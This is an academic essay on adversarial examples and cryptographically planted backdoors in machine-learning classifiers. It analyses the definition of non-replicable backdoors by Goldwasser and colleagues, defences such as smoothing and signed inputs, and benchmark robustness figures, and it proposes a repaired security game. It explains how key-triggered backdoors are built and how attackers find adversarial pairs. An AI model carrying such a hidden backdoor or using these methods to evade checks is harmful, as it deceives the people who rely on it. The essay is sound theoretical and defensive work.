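An outsider can run the test under the prediction-change definition, but seldom under the error definition, which requires knowing the correct label of every completed string. So if the inputs have independent coordinates and the model assigns each of its two labels to a fair share of inputs, even the weakest ban on adversarial examples fails once the attacker may change somewhat more than √n coordinates. Efficient attackers almost never succeed on the artificial problem of Garg and colleagues, so that problem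 must either have coordinates that depend on one another or permit only smaller changes.

The pixels of an image also depend on one another, so for images the evidence that attackers can find adversarial examples is experimental. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used a standard attack that follows the model's gradient (the direction in which small changes to the input most increase the model's error). The attack reached the 90% mark on all 192 networks. It requires the attacker to know the model's weights, or at least to estimate the gradient from queries.

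Etesami and colleagues' algorithm also takes longer as the target set becomes rarer. The planted examples of a backdoor, for instance, might make up only 2^−128 of all 10,000-bit strings. By concentration, 99% of strings are still within 818 flips of such a set, but a search whose running time grows with the inverse of the set's share could take on the order of 2^128 steps or more. The key holder can go straight from any of these strings to a planted example, while an outsider who relies on this algorithm has no realistic chance of reaching one.

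## Can any model meet the absolute requirement?

Some models can meet restricted versions of the absolute requirement, such as those that consider only attackers who are efficient or who must start from a real input. Each restriction still allows some attacks, and the methods that satisfy it reduce accuracy, take more computing time or decline to answer for some inputs. Trained image classifiers are still far from meeting even the restricted versions.

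### Separated classes

An input is real here if it can occur in the data. If any two real inputs with different correct labels are more than 2γ apart, then a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest real input has no adversarial examples within γ of any real input. When an attacker moves a real input x by at most γ to x′, every real input with a different label is still more than γ from x′, because it is more than 2γ from x. The nearest real input to x′ is at most γ away, so it has the same label as x, and the attack fails however much computing power the attacker has.

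In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this and checked whether standard image datasets are separated in this way. They scaled brightness from 0 to 1, measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any coordinate, and searched for the closest pairs with different labels.

| Images | Usual radius γ | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
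| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the radius. MNIST would pass even at the radius of 0.3 that some studies use, since its distance of 0.737 is more than 0.6. SVHN and Restricted ImageNet pass only without a few training images that are very noisy or appear twice with different labels. In SVHN, these are three of the 73,257 images.

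These measurements cover only the images collected, while the proof depends on the distance between all images that could occur. Some handwritten digits are halfway between a 4 and a 9, and a large enough collection would contain them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such images are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should both be possible there.

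The proof also doesn't show how to build the classifier, which requires access to every real input. Built from training images alone, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, and separation does not guarantee that a new photograph of a cat is closer to a training image of a cat than to one of a dog.

Separation between the classes doesn't help against an attacker who can choose both inputs. The nearest-input classifier still has to switch labels somewhere between the classes, and the attacker can find where by repeatedly halving a path from one class to the other. So even on separated data, a classifier can meet only the weakest version of the requirement, in which the attacker has to start from a real input.

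### Overlapping classes

If the classes are too close together, no classifier can satisfy even that ban. Suppose a bank has only two kinds of applicant, equally common. One kind earns 29,900 and should be refused, and the other earns 30,100 and should be approved. With γ = 200, an attacker can change either income to 30,000. The classifier has to give 30,000 some label, and that label is wrong for one of the two kinds. Robust error is the share of real inputs that an attacker can move, by at most γ, to a point where the classifier's label differs from the original input's correct label, so every classifier here has a robust error of at least one half. Without an attacker, the rule with its threshold at 30,000 makes no mistakes.

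The result depends on comparing the new label with the correct label of the original input, because the correct rule has no adversarial examples under the error reading. The original label is the right standard if the applicant has falsified the income, but the bank cannot tell from the form whether the income is false.

The argument extends to more than one pair of inputs. If 10% of the inputs can be split into separate pairs so that the two inputs in each pair have different labels and are at most 2γ apart, every classifier has a robust error of at least 5%, because it fails on at least one input in each pair. Yang and colleagues report that other researchers computed similar lower bounds for standard image datasets and got zero at the usual radii, which agrees with the separation measurements.

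When the classes overlap only slightly, a classifier can still have a low robust error. In an example by Pal and colleagues, each class fills a very thin sheet through a cube of side 2, and the two sheets cross. The classes overlap where the sheets meet, but most of each sheet is far from the other. A suitable classifier therefore has a robust error of at most slightly more than 2γ, or about 2% for γ = 0.01.

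### Averaging an untrusted model

A bank that has received a model from Snoogle can't assume that the model resembles the nearest-input classifier or is robust anywhere. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a defence, called smoothing, that doesn't require the bank to trust the model. For each input x, the bank makes many noisy copies by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, runs the model h on each copy, and uses the average of the outputs. Other researchers had used similar averages on models they trusted.

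Smoothing works because two nearby inputs have almost the same noisy copies. If x and y are much closer together than σ, the clouds of noise around them nearly coincide, so the two averages are over nearly the same set of points. They can differ only because of the small part of each cloud that does not overlap the other. If every output of h lies between −1 and 1, that part cannot have much effect. Goldwasser and colleagues state the bound

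|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − y‖,

where h̃ is the averaged model and e√2 is about 3.84. One step of their proof uses a false inequality, but the bound is correct. The standard formula for the overlap of two Gaussian clouds gives the same bound with the smaller constant √(2/π), about 0.80.

The bound holds for any h whose outputs lie in a limited range, so it applies to planted examples as well as natural ones. Even with its key, Snoogle cannot make a small change that has a large effect on the averaged output. The range must be limited because, if h could return arbitrarily large numbers, Snoogle could hide an enormous output in a tiny region, and that region would dominate the average of any noise cloud that touched it.

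The outputs also have to be real numbers, such as a credit score, because a label cannot change gradually. If the bank approves every application with an averaged score above zero, the score crosses zero somewhere between a refused and an approved application, and a tiny change there flips the decision. Smoothing protects a decision only when the score is far enough from the cut-off. For example, if the score is 0.5, the published bound guarantees that no change smaller than about 0.13σ can reverse the decision.

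Smoothing can make the model less accurate. In n dimensions the noise moves an input by about σ√n, so the average includes the model's outputs on inputs rather different from the original. Suppose the correct output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about the data, smoothing raises the model's average error by at most 2Lσ√n. Doubling σ doubles both the distance over which the bank is protected and this bound on the added error.

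They illustrate the trade-off with a model whose average error is ε and a correct output that changes very slowly, with L = n^(−3/4). Setting σ = ε·n^(1/4) at most triples the error, and an attacker then needs on the order of √n bit flips to change the output by more than a quarter. But the constants matter at realistic sizes. If ε is 0.1, each flip moves the input by a distance of 1, and the input has a million bits, their formula guarantees protection against about 0.04 flips, or just under one with the sharper constant, so neither version guarantees protection against even a single flip.

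The accuracy guarantee also requires the inputs to be spread evenly over some region, and the proof treats the correct output as zero outside it. The proof therefore works only if the correct output fades gradually to zero at the region's edge, which is hard to justify for most tasks. The version sketched for strings of bits avoids this problem, because flipping bits in a string always produces another string in the space. In practice the bank doesn't need the guarantee, because it can measure the averaged model's accuracy on its held-back applications.

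Averaging also takes computing time. By the paper's formula, the bank would have to run the model about 106,000 times to estimate an averaged output to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, or about 1,060 times to estimate it to within 0.1.

Finally, the bank has to choose σ without knowing how large Snoogle's changes are. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a supplier who knows σ can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. If the bank raises σ to cover them, the averaged model may become useless on ordinary applications.

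### Answering "don't know"

A bank that has to decide yes or no can still use averaged scores if the model is allowed to decline to answer sometimes. Suppose it approves applications with a score of at least 0.5, refuses those with a score of −0.5 or less, and answers "don't know" in between. To turn a refusal into an approval, an attacker must raise the score by at least 1, which requires changing the input by at least 0.26σ, according to the published bound. No two inputs closer than that get opposite decisions, so the model meets even the requirement that no close pair with different labels exists, as long as "don't know" doesn't count as a label. Path-halving then finds only close pairs in which one input gets a decision and the other gets "don't know".

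For the correct loan rule with a threshold of 30,000, noise with σ = 1,000 produces a "don't know" zone from about 29,326 to 30,674. If incomes are spread evenly between 10,000 and 110,000, about 1.3% of applicants fall into this zone, and staff have to decide their cases. An attacker can still push someone into the zone, for instance by changing an income of 30,700 to 30,600, which causes delay and extra work.

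This approach is known as selective classification, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe its aim as giving robust answers while declining as seldom as possible. This is much harder in many dimensions than for a single number such as income. Because of concentration of measure, a "don't know" zone more than 304 flips wide would leave fewer than 1% of random 10,000-bit strings for one of the two labels. Some systems cannot decline at all, such as the traffic-sign classifier Garg and colleagues mention, which has to produce a label in real time.

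### Signed inputs

Smoothing and separation limit even attackers with unlimited computing power. Garg and colleagues instead allow adversarial examples to exist but make them too hard to find. They use digital signatures, in which a secret signing key can produce a valid signature for any message and a public verification key can check it. Without the signing key, an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures for many others.

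The construction starts with any task and a classifier that makes few mistakes but has many adversarial examples. In the new version of the task, every input x comes with a signature for x. The new classifier rejects the input as suspicious if the signature is invalid, and otherwise labels x as the original classifier would. An employer's signature on a payslip would have the same effect in a loan application, because changing a digit of the income would make the signature invalid.

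An attacker who alters x needs a valid signature for the altered version, which an efficient attacker can't produce. A second valid signature for the same x would not help, because the classifier ignores the signature after checking it. An efficient attacker can therefore barely raise the error rate above its original level. An attacker with unlimited time can find an adversarial example for the original classifier and try every possible signature until one is valid. The signatures are short enough that replacing one counts as a small change, so nearly all the original adversarial examples still exist.

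This first design requires the learner to know the verification key, although a learning algorithm normally sees only examples. It also prevents anyone without the signing key from generating new examples. Garg and colleagues solve both problems by creating a fresh pair of keys for every example and including the verification key in the input. An attacker might then replace that key with their own and sign whatever they like. To prevent this, the input contains the verification key in an error-correcting code, a redundant encoding from which the original key can be recovered even after many bits have changed. Replacing the key would then require more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

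The protection works only if the attacker has to start from someone else's input. An attacker who can choose both inputs can create a key pair, attach the same verification key to every input along a path, sign each one, and halve the path as before. So this construction also satisfies only the weakest ban.

Garg and colleagues also prove that some assumption about hard problems is unavoidable. If one can efficiently generate a task's examples, and efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against some classifier for that task, then one can also generate logical formulas that almost always have solutions, but no efficient algorithm can find them. Cryptographers generally believe such problems exist, but nobody has proved it.

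Garg and colleagues combine their result with earlier work to obtain a task for which every efficient learning algorithm produces models that unlimited attackers can fool. On this task, an efficiently learned model can be robust only if hardness limits the attacker. Garg and colleagues leave open whether hardness can protect something like image classification. Photographs do not come with signatures, so the camera would have to sign each image before an attacker could alter it.

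Goldwasser and colleagues use signatures for the opposite purpose, to create adversarial examples that only the key holder can find.

### How robust are trained models?

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, shows how close trained models come to meeting the absolute requirement. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10 photographs and lets the attacker change each coordinate by up to 8/255. As of April 2026, the top model correctly labels 93.68% of unaltered photographs and 73.71% of photographs under attack. Its developers trained it with an additional 300 million synthetic images and published it in 2024.

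The attacker thus succeeds on 26.3% of the photographs, including the 6.3% that the model gets wrong without an attack. The attack adds 20 percentage points to the ordinary error rate, but even the weakest ban allows only a negligible increase. An attacker who can pick the most promising of ten random photographs succeeds about 95% of the time. Models have still improved substantially. The trained model in the 2019 comparison by Mahloujifar and colleagues failed on 53% at the same radius.

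Most defended models do much worse than the leader. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the results of all 186 ranked models and compares each with an ordinary model of the same or similar design.

| Images and permitted change | Models | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost compared with an ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per coordinate | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
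| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per coordinate | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per coordinate | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The last column shows how much accuracy users lose on unaltered images, when nobody is attacking. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published figure for exactly the same design and used one for a related design, so these averages are approximate.

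The closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are 0.212 apart, more than three times the 0.063 that the argument requires, so overlapping classes cannot explain the shortfall. A classifier that resists every attack on these particular photographs exists, but it seems difficult to learn one from the training images. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods of 2020 did much better on the training images than on new ones. They narrowed the gap for some of these methods with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that work on new data.

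The published accuracies under attack are also upper limits, because a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. The ranking's standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks in case developers tailor their defences to the test. Bunzel lists MeanSparse as the most robust model because it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. However, a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, which puts it second on the leaderboard.

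*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* notes that calculating a network's true robust accuracy is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for every network. One can get a guaranteed lower bound by restricting the network so that its scores never change faster than its input. If the winning label's score then leads by a large enough margin, no change within the radius can overturn it. The share of test images labelled correctly with such a margin is therefore an accuracy that no attack within the radius can reduce.

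## What does the comparative definition require, and where does its form come from?

Goldwasser and colleagues compare two games to define what it means for purchased examples not to help. Each game begins by running Backdoor, which returns a model h̃ and a key bk. An attacker then outputs a pair of inputs (x, x′) and wins if they are within γ of each other and h̃ labels them differently.

In the real game, the attacker receives the model and can request planted examples. The attacker submits an input x₁, receives x₁′ = Activate(x₁; bk), chooses x₂ after seeing x₁′, and continues for q requests. The number q can be any polynomial in n, which is again the security parameter in this section. In the ideal game, the attacker receives only the model.

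Under Definition 4.7, a backdoor is non-replicable if for every polynomial q, and every efficient real attacker R who makes q purchases and does not hand back a purchased example as x′, there is an efficient ideal attacker I such that

Pr[R outputs a winning pair] − Pr[I outputs a winning pair]

is at most negligible. The probabilities take in everything left to chance, including the training data, the key and the attackers' own random choices. A parallel version covers models that return a number instead of a label. There the attacker also names a target value, and wins if the model's output for x′ comes close enough to it.

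The difference has no absolute-value signs, so the definition allows *I* to do better than *R*. This doesn't matter in practice, because a real attacker can always skip the purchases and do what *I* does.

Suppose R succeeds with probability 0.90 at every n. If some ideal attacker also succeeds with probability 0.90, the difference is zero, and the backdoor passes as long as every other real attacker is also matched by an ideal one. The model may still be bad for the bank, since an outsider can fool it nine times out of ten, but the purchases did not raise that chance. If the best ideal attacker succeeds with probability 0.01, the purchases have raised the chance by 0.89 and the backdoor fails.

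One of the paper's constructions shows how buying an example can help that much. In it, Activate adds the key, a fixed list of numbers, to every input. A customer who has bought one example can subtract x₁ from x₁′ to recover the key, then add the key to anyone's application.

A much smaller gap, such as 0.90 against 0.89, also fails if it persists as n grows. If ideal attackers already succeed almost every time, every backdoor passes, because no purchase can raise a probability above 1. Path-halving raises the baseline that high for most models, which is a problem for the definition as printed, discussed in the next section.

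### The order of the quantifiers

The definition fixes R first and then requires some I to match it. This I may therefore contain a complete copy of R and take longer to run than R, provided its running time is still polynomial.

If the order were reversed, a single ideal attacker would have to match every real one, and harmless backdoors could fail the definition. Suppose purchases are useless, but a longer search finds natural adversarial examples more often, so that an attacker who takes n^k steps succeeds with probability k/(k + 1). A single ideal attacker has a fixed exponent, say k = 9, and succeeds with probability 0.90. A real attacker with k = 99 succeeds with probability 0.99, so the backdoor would fail by 0.09 even though no purchase ever helped. Under the actual order, we can match this real attacker with an ideal attacker who also takes n^99 steps.

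We must also choose both attackers before Backdoor runs. If we could choose I afterwards, we could write the key or a winning pair into its program, and every backdoor would pass.

### A baseline that includes the backdoor

Both games use the backdoored model h̃, not a clean one. So if planting the backdoor creates a weakness that an outsider with the model can find, that weakness raises the baseline.

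*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* illustrates the consequence with a crude backdoor. The model checks whether the least significant digits of an input contain a password and, if they do, returns the label specified in the input. The password appears in the model's description, so an ideal attacker can read it and succeed every time. Purchases cannot improve on that, so the crude backdoor is non-replicable under Definition 4.7, even though an honestly trained model would not have had this weakness.

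The comparison with an honest model has to come from undetectability. If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, any ideal attacker succeeds almost equally often on honest and backdoored models, because otherwise the bank could use the attack to detect the backdoor. If the backdoor is also non-replicable, a customer with purchases does at most negligibly better against h̃ than some attacker without purchases does against an honestly trained model. Black-box undetectability gives this result only when the ideal attacker does not need to read the weights.

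The password backdoor is not white-box undetectable, because anyone who reads the model's description will notice the password.

### What counts as a new example?

A customer who has bought an example already has a winning pair, (x₁, x₁′), so the definition needs a rule about what counts as new. Goldwasser and colleagues first consider requiring that x differ from every input the customer submitted to Activate. They then show that a customer who has learned nothing can still meet this requirement and win.

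Suppose a customer asks for a loan of 5,000.00, which the bank's model refuses. Snoogle changes the amount to 5,003.17, and the model approves it. The customer then writes down a third amount, 5,003.18. Nobody has backdoored this application, so the model most likely refuses it, as it did the original. The pair (5,003.18, 5,003.17) is close, its labels differ, and the customer never submitted 5,003.18 to Snoogle. But the only approved application in the pair is the one the customer bought from Snoogle, so the customer has no new approved application to pass on to a friend.

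Goldwasser and colleagues therefore restrict x′ instead. They call a real attacker admissible if x′ is not among the purchased examples x₁′, …, x_q′, and the definition covers only admissible attackers. The rule disqualifies the loan pair, because 5,003.17 came from Snoogle. As printed, the rule restricts only the second input of the pair, which leaves a loophole.

The rule doesn't require x to be new. If a customer finds a second way to alter an application they have already submitted, that counts as a new example, even if it differs from the purchased one by a single digit. Snoogle therefore has to stop customers from making variants of what they bought. For instance, if the backdoor ignored the applicant's middle initial, a customer could win by changing the initial in both the original and the purchased application.

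### What a listener could have computed alone

Goldwasser and colleagues say they modelled their definition on "simulation-based definitions in cryptography", and cite work from 1985 and 1991. Shafi Goldwasser also co-wrote the 1985 work (journal version: Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*), which introduced zero-knowledge proofs. These convince a listener that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

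One of their examples concerns squares in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by some number x matters. A prover wants to convince a verifier that y is a square, meaning that some w has w² = y in this arithmetic. Showing w would settle the matter but would also give w away, and nobody knows an efficient way to find w for a large x without the factors of x. The prover instead does the following many times:

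1. The prover sends a random square u.
2. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads the verifier asks for a square root of u, and on tails for a square root of u·y.
3. The prover answers, and the verifier squares the answer to check it.

If y is not a square, u and u·y cannot both be squares, so a cheating prover has at least an even chance of getting caught in each round. After m rounds, the chance of escaping detection is at most 1/2^m.

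The verifier learns nothing about w, because it could have written the whole conversation alone. With x = 77 and y = 15, for example, the verifier can start by choosing tails and the answer 10. The square of 10 is 100, which leaves 23 after division by 77. The verifier then needs a u for which 15u also leaves 23, and u = 58 works. In the resulting record, the prover sends 58, the coin shows tails and the prover answers 10. This record passes the check and looks like any genuine round, but the verifier could write it without knowing that 13 is a square root of 15 modulo 77.

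An absolute definition would require that the verifier end up unable to find a square root of y. No proof could guarantee this for x = 77, because anyone can try all 76 candidates. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff instead require that for every efficient verifier, including one that cheats, there is an efficient program, called a simulator, that works without the prover and produces records no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. The quantifiers are in the same order as in Definition 4.7, with the simulator in place of the ideal attacker.

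Zero-knowledge requires more than non-replicability. A simulator has to reproduce everything the verifier sees, so the verifier gains nothing, whereas an ideal attacker only has to match R's success rate at a single task. Snoogle's customers can therefore learn a good deal from a purchase, including that the model has a backdoor, as long as what they learn does not help them find new adversarial examples.

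### Changing a message without reading it

The work from 1991 is *Non-malleable cryptography*, by Dolev, Dwork and Naor. Its attacker sees one encrypted message and tries to produce a different one with related content. In contract bidding, for example, a company that intercepts a rival's encrypted bid should not be able to turn it into a slightly lower encrypted bid, even though doing so might not require reading either bid. Snoogle's customers attempt something similar when they try to turn one planted example into another, and Goldwasser and colleagues at one point call their own property "non-malleability".

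In *Non-Malleability*, Dwork and Naor explain the idea with a coin toss. Alice and Bob each choose a random bit, encrypt it and send it to a judge, with Alice going first. The judge decrypts both bits, and the result is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Bob can't read Alice's ciphertext, but with some encryption systems he can turn it into a new ciphertext for the same bit or the opposite one, and so decide the result. The first system that cryptographers proved secure against eavesdroppers has this weakness.

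Dolev, Dwork and Naor require only that seeing Alice's ciphertext does not help Bob match her bit. An absolute rule that he must never match it would be impossible to satisfy, because a random choice matches it half the time. The encryption passes if Bob matches the bit with probability 0.5 whether or not he sees the ciphertext, and fails if seeing it raises the probability to 1. Bob's lucky guesses have the same role as natural adversarial examples in Remark 4.8.

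The definition also requires Bob's ciphertext to differ from Alice's, since no encryption system can prevent him from sending an exact copy. For the same reason, Goldwasser and colleagues ban handing back a purchased example.

### Why Dalenius's privacy goal fails

Cynthia Dwork, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, later found that a privacy definition could fail because it compared the attacker with the wrong baseline. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can achieve this against attackers with outside information.

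Her example concerns the height of the radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and an attacker has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That alone tells the attacker little about her height. But if the database puts the Lithuanian average at, say, 66 inches, the attacker learns that Gross is 64 inches tall, whether or not she is in the database.

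The general proof uses the useful answers of any database as the key to a secret. Somebody who knows the data writes a sensitive fact in bits, for example 1011. From the answers that the database will give, they derive a random-looking string of the same length, say 0110. They combine the two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and pass the result, 1101, to the attacker. The attacker cannot predict 0110, so 1101 is useless to them until they use the database's answers to derive 0110 and recover 1011.

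The theorem compares an attacker who has both the database and the outside information with a simulator that has only the outside information. The attacker's chance of exposing a secret exceeds the simulator's by nearly 1. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this if the answers stay roughly right, because the proof can derive the string with a method that tolerates small errors.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived", but conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They point out that the attack needs little computation if the secret is easy to find in the data, so considering only efficient attackers does not make Dalenius's goal achievable.

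Encryption can achieve a similar goal because only the recipient has the key, so a message can be useful to the recipient without being useful to an eavesdropper. A database has no such key, and its users and attackers may be the same people. Snoogle's model resembles both cases, because everyone who uses it can search it for natural adversarial examples, but a key can protect the planted ones.

Dwork calls Dalenius's goal absolute, although it already compares people who have access to the database with people who don't. The second group has no access at all, so anything useful that people learn from the database can count as a breach. Definition 4.7 would have the same problem if its ideal attacker did not have the model. A real attacker could find natural adversarial examples by running the model, while an ideal attacker would have to guess them, so the backdoor would fail the definition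 even if nothing the real attacker bought was of any use.

### A comparison that databases can pass

Dwork's replacement, differential privacy, compares the database with the same database minus one person's record. Let K be the procedure that answers queries, usually with some randomness. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible answers,

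Pr[K(D₁) gives an answer in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) gives an answer in S].

Here ε is a privacy setting, not an error rate. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose an insurer consults the database and would refuse to insure Gross with probability 0.20 if her record were missing. If she adds her record, that probability is at most 0.221. Someone may still learn her height through the remark about Lithuanian women, but she could not have prevented that by staying out of the database.

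Adding noise to the answers can achieve this goal, unlike Dalenius's. One person's record changes a count of the records with a certain property by at most 1, so random noise with an average size of 10 is enough for ε = 0.1.

Definition 4.7 allows only a negligible difference, while differential privacy here lets one record change a probability by about 10%. A useful database could not meet the stricter standard. If each record made only a negligible difference, replacing all the records one by one would still hardly change the answers, so they would tell users almost nothing about the data. Definition 4.7 can be stricter because the bank does not need the planted examples to be informative.

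### Why signatures can have an absolute definition

Digital signatures, which Garg and colleagues used to make inputs tamper-proof, have a security definition with only one game. In Goldwasser and colleagues' version, the attacker receives the public verification key and can request signatures on messages of their choice. The attacker wins by producing a valid message-signature pair that they did not receive through these requests. A new signature on a previously signed message therefore counts as a forgery, just as a variant of a purchased example counts as new in Definition 4.7. A signature scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker has at most a negligible chance of winning.

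This is an absolute requirement, and schemes that satisfy it exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. A designer can satisfy it because they choose which signatures are valid. Suppose signatures are 256 bits long and the scheme accepts exactly one for each message. A random guess then succeeds with probability 1/2^256, and nothing outside the scheme forces the designer to accept more signatures.

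The designer of a loan classifier has much less freedom, because the data largely determine which applications the model should approve. Any model that approves some applications and refuses others has winning pairs that the designer did not choose and may not know about. An absolute definition works when every forbidden object comes from the design, as forged signatures do, but natural adversarial examples come from the training data and the task.

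An absolute definition is the better choice where one is possible, because it implies the comparative one but not vice versa. If an attacker's chance of success is negligible even with purchases, the purchases cannot have raised it by more than a negligible amount. But a useless signature scheme that accepts every signature would pass a comparative test, because anyone can forge without requesting signatures, so requests do not help. The password backdoor passes Definition 4.7 for the same reason.

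An absolute definition might work for backdoors too if it covered only inputs that set off the planted mechanism. The informal definition in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* can be read this way. It requires that no efficient algorithm, given a list of inputs and their backdoored versions, can produce a new input and its backdoored version. Since Snoogle designs the mechanism, it can make triggering inputs as hard to produce as valid signatures.

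But this narrower ban would not cover customers who use their purchases to find natural adversarial examples. A customer might learn from a purchased application, for instance, that the model is oversensitive to one field of the form, and then look for other weaknesses there. Goldwasser and colleagues want to exclude this too, since they require that planted examples give no help in finding new adversarial examples "of any form".

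## Does the definition as printed say what its authors mean?

Goldwasser and colleagues wrote Definition 4.7 to capture whether planted examples help customers make new ones. But a backdoor that works on every input satisfies the printed definition exactly when an attacker who has only the backdoored model can almost always find a close pair of inputs with different labels. For such a backdoor, the definition tests whether the model is easy to fool, not whether customers can copy the backdoor.

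The proof has two short arguments, one about the rule on purchased examples and one about path-halving. Both are easy to check, but neither is a published result, and there seems to be no published criticism of the definition's wording.

### Handing back a purchase in reverse

A model might refuse every application, perhaps because its training data contained no approvals. Snoogle adds a backdoor that makes the model approve an application if some of its digits form a valid digital signature, which only the key holder can produce.

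A customer submits an application x₁ and buys x₁′, which the model approves. The customer then outputs the pair in reverse, with x = x₁′ and x′ = x₁. The two inputs are close and their labels differ. The rule on purchased examples applies only to x′. Here x′ is the customer's own application, which Activate never returned, so the customer wins the real game every time.

An attacker in the ideal game has bought nothing, and the model refuses every unsigned application, so this attacker can win only by forging a signature, which has a negligible chance of success. The gap between the chances of winning the two games is therefore almost 1, and the backdoor fails the definition even though the customer has learned nothing about how to alter anyone else's application.

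Goldwasser and colleagues use this kind of backdoor to prove their main theorem, that every training procedure has a backdoor that is non-replicable and black-box undetectable. Their proof shows that x′ cannot contain a valid signature, but it doesn't rule out one in x, so it doesn't cover the reversed pair.

The theorem is still true as printed because of the crude backdoor whose password appears in plain text in the model's description. That backdoor satisfies the definition because an ideal attacker can read the password, and it is black-box undetectable because someone who can only submit applications has almost no chance of guessing it.

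The reversal works against any backdoor, as long as the customer can find one input that Activate can flip. So for every such backdoor, some real attacker wins with certainty. The definition then requires an ideal attacker whose chance of winning is at most negligibly below 1, which proves half of the claim.

### When every backdoor passes

The other half is simpler. Every backdoor passes if some ideal attacker already wins almost every time, and path-halving does so against almost any ordinary classifier.

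Some backdoors satisfy the printed definition even though a customer can copy them after a single purchase. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* describes one in which the model stores only a scrambled version of a password. No efficient attacker can recover the password from the scrambled version, but every planted example contains the password, so a customer can copy it from the first purchase into a friend's application. The paper therefore calls this design replicable and adds signatures to prevent the copying. On an ordinary loan classifier, however, the design satisfies the printed definition without the signatures.

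The backdoor in which Activate adds a fixed key to every input is a more striking case. Goldwasser and colleagues call it "highly replicable", but if adding the key flips every label, the backdoor satisfies their definition whatever the model was trained to do.

Suppose an ideal attacker draws random inputs from a Gaussian cloud whose standard deviation in each coordinate is 100 times the length of the key. Adding the key to every point changes the probability of any event by at most 0.4 percentage points. It also flips every label, so the share of approvals in the shifted cloud equals the share of refusals in the original one. Approvals and refusals must therefore each make up between 49.8% and 50.2% of the original cloud. Twenty random inputs will include both labels in all but about two of every million attempts, and path-halving between two inputs with different labels then completes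 the attack. If the attacker draws n inputs instead of 20, where n is the security parameter, the chance of missing a label is negligible.

The printed definition lets the attacker choose both inputs, so it treats being able to find some close pair as equal to being able to change any given application. The verdict on ordinary models could be defended on the grounds that purchases don't help outsiders find a close pair if they can already find one almost every time. But Snoogle's customers want to change the outcome of a particular application. A customer who has extracted the key can do that, while the pair that path-halving finds may be nowhere near the application in question.

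### A target the attacker can choose

The version for models that return a number has a different fault. The attacker's pair wins if the model's output for x′ is within a distance β of the target the attacker named. This condition doesn't involve the model's output for x, so it doesn't require the output to change.

Suppose the model gives an application a credit score of 0.37. An ideal attacker can submit that application as both x and x′ and choose 0.37 as the target. This strategy wins every time against every model, so every backdoor passes.

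Goldwasser and colleagues may have meant the target to be either −1 or 1, as in their definition of a backdoor for such models, but the winning condition does not require this. Even if it did, the attacker would only need an unaltered application with an extreme score, such as 0.95 when β = 0.1.

The restricted version does work in one case, when all honest scores lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Only a planted mechanism can then produce a score within 0.1 of −1 or 1. The attacker cannot submit a purchased example as x′, so they have to make a new one. Reversing a purchase doesn't help, because the condition uses only the score of x′.

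### Repairing the comparison

The smallest repair is to apply the rule on purchased examples to both inputs, so that neither x nor x′ may come from Activate. Goldwasser and colleagues almost certainly intended this. They introduced the rule to stop an attack that they say succeeds because it "reuses backdoored examples", and the reversed pair also reuses one.

The extended rule also completes their proof for signatures. Unless the customer has forged a signature, the customer knows no validly signed inputs except purchases, so neither input in an allowed pair contains a valid signature. The backdoor then doesn't affect either label, and any winning pair would also have won on the original model.

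But the extended rule does nothing about path-halving, whose pairs contain no purchases. To deal with that, the definition has to take the choice of starting point away from the attacker, as Garg and colleagues did in their game for robust classifiers. The repaired game would run as follows:

1. Backdoor produces the model and the key, and the attacker receives the model.
2. In the real game only, the attacker buys planted examples.
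3. The game draws an input x from the data and gives it to the attacker.
4. The attacker outputs x′, and wins if it is within γ of x, has a different label from x, and neither input is a purchased example.

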